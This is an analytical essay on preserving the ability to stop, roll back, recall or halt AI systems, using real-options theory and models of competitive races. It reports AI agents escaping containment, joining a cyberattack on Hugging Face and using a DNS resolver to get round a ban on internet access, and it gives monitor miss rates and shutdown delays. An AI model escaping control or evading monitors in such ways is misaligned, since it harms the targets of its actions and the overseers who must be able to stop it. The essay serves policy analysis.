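# Preserving the ability to reverse course as AI competition intensifies

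## What reversing course means and what it requires

Reversing course on artificial intelligence (AI) means stopping, withdrawing or undoing an AI system, or a whole line of AI development, after people have begun to build it or rely on it. A company reverses course when it switches off a model that misbehaves. Governments would do so on a far larger scale if they agreed to ban training more capable models. The *option to reverse* is the ability to take such a step later, without any obligation to do so. It resembles an option in finance, such as the right to sell a share at a fixed price before a certain date. The holder may never use it, using it costs something, and it can expire. To *exercise* the option to reverse is to carry out the stop or the reversal.

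*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that even governments that see no grounds for restraining AI today have reason to preserve their ability to do so later. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that favours an international halt to AI development, so his urgency is unsurprising. But much of his argument concerns chips and copying, and that part does not depend on how dangerous one expects AI to become.

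By late 2026, reversing course had become a practical question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing to build the most capable ("frontier") models, with developers of freely downloadable models, the best of them Chinese, a few months behind. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) got out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). On July 23, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario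 Amodei, called for slower progress, his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches, a debate Hall follows in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Klonick, however, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the trouble with the July breach was self-serving hype that steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

### What there is to stop

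An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*. *Training* sets those numbers, and *inference* is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both need specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). *Compute* means the chips and the processing they supply.

Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it (inference). To prevent training, an authority has to watch a limited number of very large sites, whereas preventing the use of an existing model requires finding every small machine that might hold a copy. Barnett concludes that governments would do far better to stop a dangerous model from being created than to contain it afterwards, though he allows that new methods could make the distinction between training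 and inference less clear.

A model's weights are easy to copy. Those of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training, because they run the model on many chips at once and save intermediate versions.

The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights to itself and sells access over the internet, so it can stop customers from using the model by cutting off their access. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can later take down the download page, but this doesn't stop people who have already downloaded the weights from using the model.

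### Shutdown, rollback, recall and halt

*Shutdown* means stopping a running AI system. Companies call a shutdown a pause when they expect it to end. OpenAI shut down the agents attacking Hugging Face when it discovered them in July. Immediately after the incident, it also paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A shutdown leaves the weights intact, and OpenAI restarted some of this work fairly soon under tighter controls.

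*Rollback* means replacing a deployed system with an earlier version or with the arrangement it displaced. A developer can return its customers to last month's model if it has kept that model ready to run. A bank that has handed its call centre to an AI system can go back only if it can still find people to answer the phones. OpenAI did something loosely like a rollback in September 2026, though the internal model involved was still in training and no customer depended on it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that, after the model got around the restrictions on its training environment, the company decided not to resume training it and planned a fresh run with improvements to its alignment (the work of making a system behave as its developers intend).

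*Recall* means withdrawing copies of a model that other people already have. For Kimi, a family of Chinese open-weight models, a recall would require every person and firm with a copy to delete it, and the developer cannot make them do so. Even when a developer has shared weights with only a small group, Barnett thinks authorities might stop the spread but would find it extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy. A developer that deletes its own model would have the same difficulty proving this to a rival state. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

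A *halt* stops a class of AI development across many actors. No one has yet carried one out on frontier AI. In the plan that Barnett works from, governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute and move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train, and inspect one another's compliance. Existing models could keep running, provided none was already catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI's decision to suspend some of its training for two weeks that summer was not a halt, because its competitors carried on.

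A *kill switch* can refer to any mechanism for rapid emergency shutdown. DW, the German broadcaster, explained after the July breach that such switches come in different types and levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. But no switch exists for AI as a whole.

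### Who holds the option, and what it consists of

A single developer can reverse course on the systems it runs itself. It can do so immediately and without anyone's permission, but it cannot stop a rival's model.

A government can give orders to any company within its jurisdiction. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so the order in effect became a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein objects that the government has this enormous power but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. The order worked because Anthropic was an American company and its models were closed. Such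 an order would not affect a Chinese developer's models or weights that people have already downloaded.

Several governments acting together could in principle carry out a halt. Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint requires governments to act together, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. Developers have also talked of slowing down together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes collective action among the leading companies, combined with government measures and international collaboration. Companies that coordinate without governments may face challenges under competition law. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's appeal had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. An agreement among developers therefore probably needs government support.

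Anyone able to reverse course needs some idea of what would justify doing so. In its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, OpenAI promises that if a model reaches "Critical" risk, it will stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) explained that a model could reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It kept many Astra workloads paused and its largest planned training run of one type on hold, but let some Astra training continue under its strictest security rules. The policy still left OpenAI to decide how much to stop when the evidence was preliminary.

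The *cost of reversing* (k) is what the holder loses by stopping: services, revenue, and position against rivals. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards that summer. The holder also bears a separate cost for keeping the option available, even if it never stops anything. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. For a group of governments, the cost of a halt depends heavily on whether existing models can keep running. Barnett writes that if states do not trust the devices that monitor one another's chips, they might have to power the chips off as a last resort, and would then lose the economic benefit of inference too.

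*Reliability* (q) is the chance that, when a reversal is warranted, someone sees the warning, someone gives the order and the system stops. *Expiry* is the point after which reversal is impossible without unacceptable sacrifices. For a recall of published model weights, that point may come within hours, once strangers have downloaded them. The option to halt AI development fades more slowly, as chips spread and training gets cheaper, and nobody can say when it will end. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, so he advises them to act early.

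### Five conditions for an option that can be used

A holder can use the option only if someone notices the problem in time, someone has the authority to order a stop, the order reaches every copy, the stop takes effect fast enough, and the holder can bear the consequences of stopping. The first four conditions determine how reliable the stop is, and small weaknesses in them compound. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the stop would succeed only about two times in three.

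Problems are hard to notice. Axios reported that Anthropic's monitor missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials, and reliably caught only eight. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company made this judgement after it had studied the attack. Governments depend on what developers tell them. An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and TechSpot reported that the Australian authorities heard of it only in September.

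Authority means that a particular person is allowed to give the order and knows when to give it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. A rule made in advance helps them do this. At OpenAI, staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. US law gives the federal government no equally clear rule. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

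Whether a cutoff can reach an AI system depends on where its copies are. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that a cutoff on a company's own premises is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He called doing the same across the world almost impossible. He also thought local measures could have been enough for the incidents that had occurred by then, which is a fair argument against treating every failure as a reason for a global switch.

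How quickly people need to be able to stop an AI system depends on what it can do in the meantime. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Reaching that decision takes much longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if every target were met, the stop could come about an hour after monitoring first picked up the activity.

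A holder that meets all these requirements may still decide that it would lose too much by stopping. Vermeer doubts that companies have the incentive to use a kill switch, even when one is trivial to build, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and weaken their competitive position.

On September 20, 2026, an automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI. An agent working on an information-search task had no permission to use the internet, but it had access to a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot, Kahn reported. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Without the automatic shutdown, the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. OpenAI had noticed the problem, had full authority over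 the run and could do without it, yet the stop came far too late. The delay seems to have done little harm, since the agent was using the chatbot to help answer a research question. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could have done much more harm in the same time.

When the September shutdown failed, the model kept running. By contrast, OpenAI says it built Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. Nitzberg suggested to Hall a similar arrangement for data-centre chips, which would stop working unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. Such designs protect against a broken shutdown switch, but they also let a fault in the safety system interrupt legitimate work. A company that loses enough research time to false stops will be tempted to loosen the controls.

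## What the ability to reverse is worth

Maintaining the ability to stop costs money every day, and the benefit comes only if something goes wrong. To judge whether the spending is justified, a developer or government needs some idea of what the option to reverse is worth. Economists have had a way of working this out since the 1970s.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied whether to develop wild land when the development can't be undone and the value of leaving the land alone is still uncertain. They showed that a planner who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving will develop too readily, because preserving the land keeps both choices open until the planner knows more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that could build a factory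 holds something like a financial option, and building the factory uses up that option, so they count its loss as part of the cost of building. Economists call this approach *real-options theory* because it deals with assets like factories and land instead of shares.

### Waiting to learn

Suppose a single decision-maker, who counts every benefit and harm to society, is deciding whether to deploy a new AI system. Deployment yields 10 units, say billions of dollars, in the first year. After that, there is a 0.7 probability that the system turns out to be safe and yields another 40, and a 0.3 probability that it turns out to be harmful and causes a loss of 60. The decision-maker wants the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

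If nobody can reverse the deployment, it is worth 10 + (0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 60) = 20. That is more than zero, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour deploying.

But suppose the decision-maker can find out whether the system is harmful just by waiting a year. Waiting gives up the first year's 10, but the decision-maker then deploys only if the system is safe. This is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28, which makes waiting the better choice.

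Someone who waited a year and learned nothing would still deploy in the second year, because the average result is positive, and would expect to gain only 10. The difference between 28 and 10 is the *quasi-option value*: the extra value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before the holder must make it. Here it is 18, which is exactly the expected loss that the information prevents (0.3 × 60). The general formula is

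quasi-option value = E[max(deploy, do not deploy)] − max(E[deploy], E[do not deploy]),

where E means expected value. The first term is the average result for someone who chooses after hearing the news, and the second is the result for someone who chooses beforehand. As Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains, the first can never be smaller than the second.

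Dixit and Pindyck instead measure the value of being able to postpone. The best plan is worth 28 when postponement is possible and 20 when the choice is now or never, so the difference is 8. This is 10 less than the quasi-option value because postponing also sacrifices the first year's income. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but other economists found a mistake in the proof and Fisher later conceded the point, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

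The distinction affects how much to pay for safety research. A developer that is free to deploy today should pay at most 8 for research that would reveal whether the system is harmful, since without the research it would deploy and expect 20. A government that has already committed to a year's halt should pay up to 18, because without the research it will end the halt knowing no more than when it began.

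An irreversible choice can be right even when quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to the economist Myrick Freeman, who they thought had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. If deployment yielded 25 in the first year instead of 10, deploying irreversibly would be worth 35 and waiting would still be worth 28. The decision-maker should then deploy, even though the quasi-option value would still be 18.

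### Adding a way back

Now suppose that the decision-maker can deploy at once and roll the system back after a year if it proves harmful. Rollback costs k, and it works with probability q. When it works, the decision-maker loses k instead of 60, so it saves 60 − k. Harm occurs with probability 0.3, so the deployment is worth

20 + 0.3q(60 − k).

If k is 10 and rollback always works, deployment is worth 35, more than waiting. If rollback works only half the time, deployment is worth 27.5, slightly less than waiting. The two are worth the same when rollback works about 53% of the time.

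| Reliability (q) | Deployment if k = 10 | Deployment if k = 30 | Deployment if k = 50 | Waiting to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 28 |
| 0.66 | 29.9 | 25.9 | 22.0 | 28 |
| 1 | 35 | 29 | 23 | 28 |

If each of the four conditions for a working stop holds nine times in ten, rollback has a reliability of 0.66. At that reliability, deploying immediately is only a little better than waiting, even when the cost of reversing is low. Once that cost exceeds about 33, immediate deployment is no longer the better choice, even if rollback is perfectly reliable. The cost tends to rise as people come to depend on a system.

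The rollback adds up to 15 to the value of deployment. A decision-maker that could have waited gains only 7, because waiting was already worth 28 and deployment with a perfect rollback is worth 35. A developer that cannot wait, perhaps because a rival would deploy first, gains the full 15. The value also depends on how likely the decision-maker thinks harm is. Someone who puts the chance at 3% instead of 30% would value the same rollback at 1.5 at most, so optimistic developers will tend to spend too little on it.

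The formula leaves out false alarms. If the holder also rolls back a safe system one time in ten, it gives up the 40 and loses another 10 on an unnecessary rollback, which reduces the value of deployment by 3.5. That reduction is tolerable if the rollback is otherwise reliable, but a holder whose rollback works only 60% of the time would do better to wait.

### Slow to start and slow to stop

Even a holder with a perfectly reliable stop may rationally be slow to use it. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) studies a firm that pays one sum to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. Suppose that the firm's running costs are 100 a month, the monthly interest on its entry cost is 6 and the monthly interest on its exit cost is 3. If prices never changed, the firm would enter at any price above 106 and leave at any price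 below 97. Dixit showed that when prices are unpredictable, the firm should wait for a price higher than 106 to enter and lower than 97 to leave. Waiting lets an idle firm see whether prices fall before it pays to enter, and lets an active firm see whether they recover before it pays to leave. The gap between the conditions that justify starting an activity and the worse conditions needed to justify stopping it is called *hysteresis*. Dixit found that it was significant even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

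The AI example shows why. Suppose the later gain of 40 or loss of 60 is spread evenly over four quarters, and stopping costs 10 and is permanent. If no more information is coming, the decision-maker should start the system only if the chance of harm is below 40%, and should stop a running system only if it is above 50%. If conclusive evidence will arrive after one quarter, whether or not the system is running, the decision-maker should be more hesitant both to start the system and to stop it.

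| | Start if the chance of harm is below | Stop if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| No further evidence is coming | 40% | 50% |
| Conclusive evidence arrives next quarter | 29% | 77% |

So an operator that believes its system is more likely than not to be harmful may still be right, by its own calculation, to keep it running for another quarter, because it risks losing 15 in that time, while a permanent stop would give up a possible gain of 40.

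The calculation assumes that the operator can still stop next quarter. If it can certainly stop today but a later attempt would work only half the time, it should stop once the chance of harm passes 61%. An operator that doubts its ability to stop later should therefore act on weaker evidence. The cost of restarting matters too. If the operator can pause for the same cost of 10 and restart at no cost, it should pause once the chance of harm passes 57%, instead of waiting for 77%. This is a good argument for making shutdowns easy to undo, by keeping the weights intact and the customers' arrangements in place, since people will be more willing to order a stop they can reverse.

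### Adopting a technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extended the theory from a single decision to a whole economy. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, each sector that has adopted it has a probability η of being unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to remove language models once they are in use, even if the models clearly harm learning.

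When the possible damage is large, a sector should adopt the new technology only if

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × (lifetime loss from being unable to switch back).

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so. The rule calls for caution only because a sector might get stuck with the new technology. If every sector could always switch back, η and the right-hand side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one.

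As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and it becomes safe for more sectors to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman work through a case with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average of 20 years before it arrives, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that an adopting sector cannot switch back. Full adoption should then take about 43 years if AI raises the growth rate by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises it by 1.8. In the slower-growth case, if the chance of being unable to switch back were 10% instead of 50%, with everything else unchanged, full adoption should take about 22 years, roughly two decades less.

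Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with a technology's capabilities, so a better technology should sometimes spread more slowly. When the damage would exceed the technology's output, faster improvement makes getting stuck with it worse, while a short delay gives up relatively little. Faster improvement justifies faster adoption if the damage would be smaller than the output.

The decades are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts to 20% to include lesser harms, and they assumed the damage figures. Their model also applies only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, which they set at 4% a year. Many people in the AI industry expect faster growth than that.

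The comparison between firms and society is more robust, since it assumes only that firms don't bear all of the harm they cause. Under that assumption, firms adopt too early, and sectors sometimes adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where those are impractical, a rule that lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and makes high-damage ones wait.

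### When people learn only by deploying

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. Many developers would disagree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that he believed AI's risks were real but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn."

Freeman raised this objection to quasi-option value in 1984. If the only way to learn about a development is to begin it, then nothing is learned by waiting, and the case for some development gets stronger. Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic but doubted that it applies often. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. They added that the amount of development needed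 to get the information matters a good deal.

In the running example, suppose that waiting reveals nothing, but deploying the system irreversibly to a tenth of its users for a year shows for certain whether it is harmful. This pilot is worth 27.2, nearly as much as learning for free. If the pilot gives an answer only half the time, it is worth 19.1, slightly less than deploying everywhere at once.

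*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) models the chance of detecting harm as rising with the share of the economy that uses AI. If regulators can reverse adoption, learning by deployment always favours going faster. Even a pessimist who expects a loss in the first period may want to deploy to find out whether AI is harmful. In the running example, if the chance of harm were 60%, irreversible deployment would be worth −10, but deployment with a reliable rollback costing 10 would be worth 20. If regulators cannot reverse adoption, optimists should hold back somewhat, while pessimists may allow a little adoption they would otherwise have forbidden. If learning can take place in a laboratory instead, it is never a reason to speed up adoption.

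Gans rightly points out that laboratory tests can miss harms that emerge only when millions of people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless at first and have much broader effects later. Learning by deployment suits harms that people can notice and survive, but it makes little sense for a harm so large that its first occurrence would leave nobody able to order a rollback.

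Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a danger of that kind, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The question is when to pause development for safety research, given that stronger models may make the research more productive. A short pause reduces the total danger if

(knowledge gained per month × danger still ahead) > danger per month from the current model.

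Gan applies this to an 18-month period of rapid progress, using figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. In the baseline, a 12-month pause at the start reduces it to 15%, and no later pause does better. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings also become obsolete. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early findings become obsolete, the best time to pause is after about nine months. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

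Surveys of AI researchers put the median chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, far below 75%, but Gan's best starting dates for a pause do not depend on this figure. Building more before pausing gains a little in one case and nothing in the baseline, while waiting too long can be much worse. In the baseline, the developer can still stop after about the sixteenth month, but a pause that begins then and moves no extra compute into safety research increases the danger. The existing model is already dangerous by that point, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

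### Testing first, then approving or withdrawing

A regulator can combine the two kinds of caution by allowing a small deployment and deciding about the rest afterwards. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose doing this in two stages. First, the regulator either permits full release or limits the developer to a test on a set number of users. Then it uses the results to decide whether to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The size of the test depends on the expected value of the information compared with the harm from each additional user.

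Developers have their own reasons to run such tests, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. But a developer that ignores most of the harm to others will test on too many users and sometimes release a system that the regulator would withdraw.

Guerreiro and colleagues show why economists' usual remedy, making the developer pay for the harm, may not work here. A developer that believes its system is safe expects to pay very little, so the tax does not restrain it. The regulator could in theory adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, but it cannot observe them, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower rate. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

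The second stage is the weak point, because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a withdrawn system does no further harm and that withdrawing it has no downside beyond the lost benefits. In the running example, this means the rollback always works and causes no other losses. They note that if release is irreversible, the regulator can only allow or forbid it. This is right for published weights, which soon spread to everyone once they are released to anyone. It seems too pessimistic for a system that a developer can confine to a few hospitals. Those hospitals might never go back, but the regulator could still use what it learned there to protect the others.

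### The regulator's own option

The value of waiting can also be an argument against regulating early. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option too, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they understand what needs regulating. A hasty law may fix the wrong problem, and Rinehart thinks existing powers, including product recall and consumer protection, can deal with much of what goes wrong in the meantime.

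The logic is sound, but waiting preserves a regulator's option to act only if regulation remains possible in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out the same difficulty in climate policy, where a government has to weigh the unrecoverable expense of acting now against the irreversible warming that delay allows.

For AI, that comparison depends on the rule. Rinehart's case for waiting is strong for detailed requirements on how companies build their models, which could impose large costs and might soon be out of date. It is much weaker for rules on publishing model weights, because no recall order can retrieve published weights, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad law, although it may find this difficult. A law that requires developers to maintain a working shutdown mechanism preserves the option of shutting a system down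 without committing the government to use it, and Rinehart wants regulators to have such options. Advocates of "radical optionality" in AI law similarly want governments to build these powers before deciding whether to use them.

### When nobody decides to stop

Everything so far assumes that the holder will stop when the evidence calls for it. Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), argue that companies often do not. Companies like to describe a series of small investments as an option, because they can supposedly abandon the project at any stage. But spending in instalments limits losses only if somebody abandons the project when the results are bad.

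Adner and Levinthal explain why it is hard to abandon a research project. The holder of a financial option can look up the share price and knows when the option expires. A research project usually has neither a clear price nor a deadline. Nor can anyone prove that it has failed, since a team that misses its target can always say that more time, more money or a different market would have made the difference. The people who run the project also have more to lose from its cancellation than the executives who oversee a dozen others. At one technology firm, managers spoke of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally recognised it should end but repeatedly reprieved.

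AI development has most of these features. A developer that finds a dangerous tendency in a model can nearly always propose another round of training to remove it, roughly as OpenAI did when it planned a fresh training run in September 2026. That may well have been sensible, but a developer that responds to every failure with another attempt never uses its option to stop the line of development, even if it stops particular models.

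The remedy is to set in advance the conditions for stopping, with strict deadlines, narrow goals and formal decisions about whether to continue. Adner and Levinthal would expect companies that treat their projects as real options to abandon them earlier and more often than other companies. An outsider could use this to roughly test a developer's promises, by asking how many projects it has ended on safety grounds and how soon after the first warning it ended them.

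Some failed projects lead to unplanned discoveries, and a company that follows such rules and stops on schedule will miss a few of them. That loss may be acceptable if the alternative is a rollback that never happens. In the running example, a team that gets another extension whenever there is bad news has a reliability of zero, so its deployment is worth 20, the same as with no rollback.

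## How competition erodes the option

A developer can wait for evidence only if the opportunity to deploy will still be there afterwards. In the running example, waiting a year to find out whether a system is harmful was worth 28, compared with 20 for deploying it irreversibly at once. Suppose there is a probability r that a rival takes the whole market during that year and leaves the developer with nothing. Waiting is then worth 28 × (1 − r), so the developer should deploy immediately if r is above about 29%. The rival can make the same calculation. If each firm expects the other to deploy soon, both will deploy now, although either would have waited if it had no competitor.

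In economics, *preemption* means acting early to prevent a rival from acting first, and a contest of this kind is a *preemption game*. Suppose an investment costs 100 and its value is rising unsteadily. A firm with no rivals might wait until the value reaches 180, in case it falls again. But if there are two identical firms and the second to invest gets nothing, a firm that expects its rival to invest at 180 should invest at 179. The rival should then invest at 178, and so on. The undercutting stops only near 100, where there is no profit left to compete for.

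### How much waiting survives

In *Option Exercise Games*, Grenadier (2002) found that competition can greatly reduce the value of waiting to invest. A firm with no competitors waits until it expects a large profit, but competing firms invest when the expected profit is barely above zero, which leaves them almost no margin for bad news. Firms in this model settle their plans in advance. If firms can respond to one another as they go, the value of waiting may disappear completely, though milder outcomes are possible too.

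People behave in much the same way when real money is at stake, at least in small amounts. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea tested the theory in a laboratory in *Preemption Games* (2010). Their 2008 working paper describes 72 students who watched the value of an investment rise and fall, knowing that the opportunity could vanish at any moment. Each student had a private cost of investing, between 50 and 80 points. The first to invest received the value minus that cost, and the others received nothing. The students played ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in random groups of three, for a total of 600 contests.

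Students playing alone typically invested when the value reached about 80 under one set of conditions and about 87 under another, where in theory they should wait longer. In groups of three, they invested at about 66 or 67 under both. Competition made them invest earlier and stop responding to the difference in conditions. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time. Students accepted smaller and smaller profits as the session went on, although the theory predicted that behaviour would be stable from round to round. The experiment did not test how people race when losing control of the technology would hurt everyone, since the worst result for any student was to earn nothing in a round.

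Competing firms sometimes wait instead of rushing. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, considered two firms that want the same patent. Each decides when to start an expensive research project, which may produce the discovery at any time after that. Starting first gives a firm a head start but also gives its rival a reason to hurry, because the rival's chance of winning shrinks while it waits. If the head start would be short, both firms may prefer to hold off, and they can end up waiting even longer than a single firm would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end and everyone sprints.

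Joint delay is more likely when the value of the prize is very uncertain and research produces discoveries slowly. When research succeeds almost immediately, the leader invests as soon as it can break even, much as in Grenadier's model. Even where joint delay is possible, the firms may race if each expects the other to. The leading AI developers started long ago, so Weeds's result offers more hope for lines of development that nobody has begun, such as a risky new training method, than for the current race.

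### Releasing AI before it is ready

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the theory to two AI developers whose models get better and safer with development time, though more slowly as they approach their best. The first to release gets a larger share of the market. Suppose each year of work removes 63% of a model's remaining shortcomings and the developers discount future profits at 10% a year. A single developer would release after about 29 months, with the model at 91% of its best quality. With two developers and a modest advantage for the first, which gets 60% of the market, Qi's formula puts the first release after less than nine months, at about half the best quality.

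Qi also finds that a mandatory waiting period before release can backfire. Suppose a regulator makes developers wait three months between declaring an AI system finished and releasing it, and forbids changes in the meantime. In Qi's model, developers declare their systems finished three months sooner. They release on the same date as before, but quality drops from about 51% to 37%. A minimum quality standard works better because developers cannot meet it by declaring a system finished early.

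This is a fair warning about waiting periods during which nothing happens. It applies less well when outsiders test the AI system and can block its release, because in Qi's model nobody learns anything by waiting. Qi also assumes that better AI systems are safer, but for the dangers that worry many AI researchers, such as help with cyberattacks, more capable systems can be more harmful.

### When everyone shares the catastrophe

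It would be natural to expect a large enough danger to restrain the racers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the player that deploys first (the leader) keeps most and the other player (the follower) gets a share S. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe, and each player loses D, no matter who deployed it. The expected payoffs are therefore

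leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player prefers leading to following when the leader's payoff is higher. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other:

leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

The players will therefore race once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the follower gets nothing, and each player would lose 20 in a catastrophe.

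| Threshold | Formula when S = 0 | Value of V |
|---|---|---|
| Leading beats following | I/π | 1.25 |
| The leader expects to break even | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 6.25 |
| The two players together expect to break even | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | 11.25 |

If AGI is worth 4, the leader expects to lose 1.8 and the follower expects to lose 4, so each player would rather deploy at a loss than let the rival deploy. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 6.25 the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of catastrophe from 20 to 40 raises the leader's break-even point to 11.25 but leaves the race threshold at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. The joint threshold, which is also 11.25 at the original cost, counts only the two players' losses. If the catastrophe also harmed other people, AGI would have to be worth more than that to justify deployment.

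Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth about zero instead of −4. With the same numbers, a first strike becomes attractive only above 6.25, and that threshold rises with the losses from war.

If Tan is right, warnings lose much of their value. In the running example, reliable news about harm was worth 18 because the decision-maker would respond by not deploying. A player that will deploy regardless of the news gains nothing from it. Tan therefore predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the players' incentives.

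The race speeds up further when a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Such a player compares its own chance of deploying safely with the rival's lower one, and D no longer cancels. With S = 0, it gains

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

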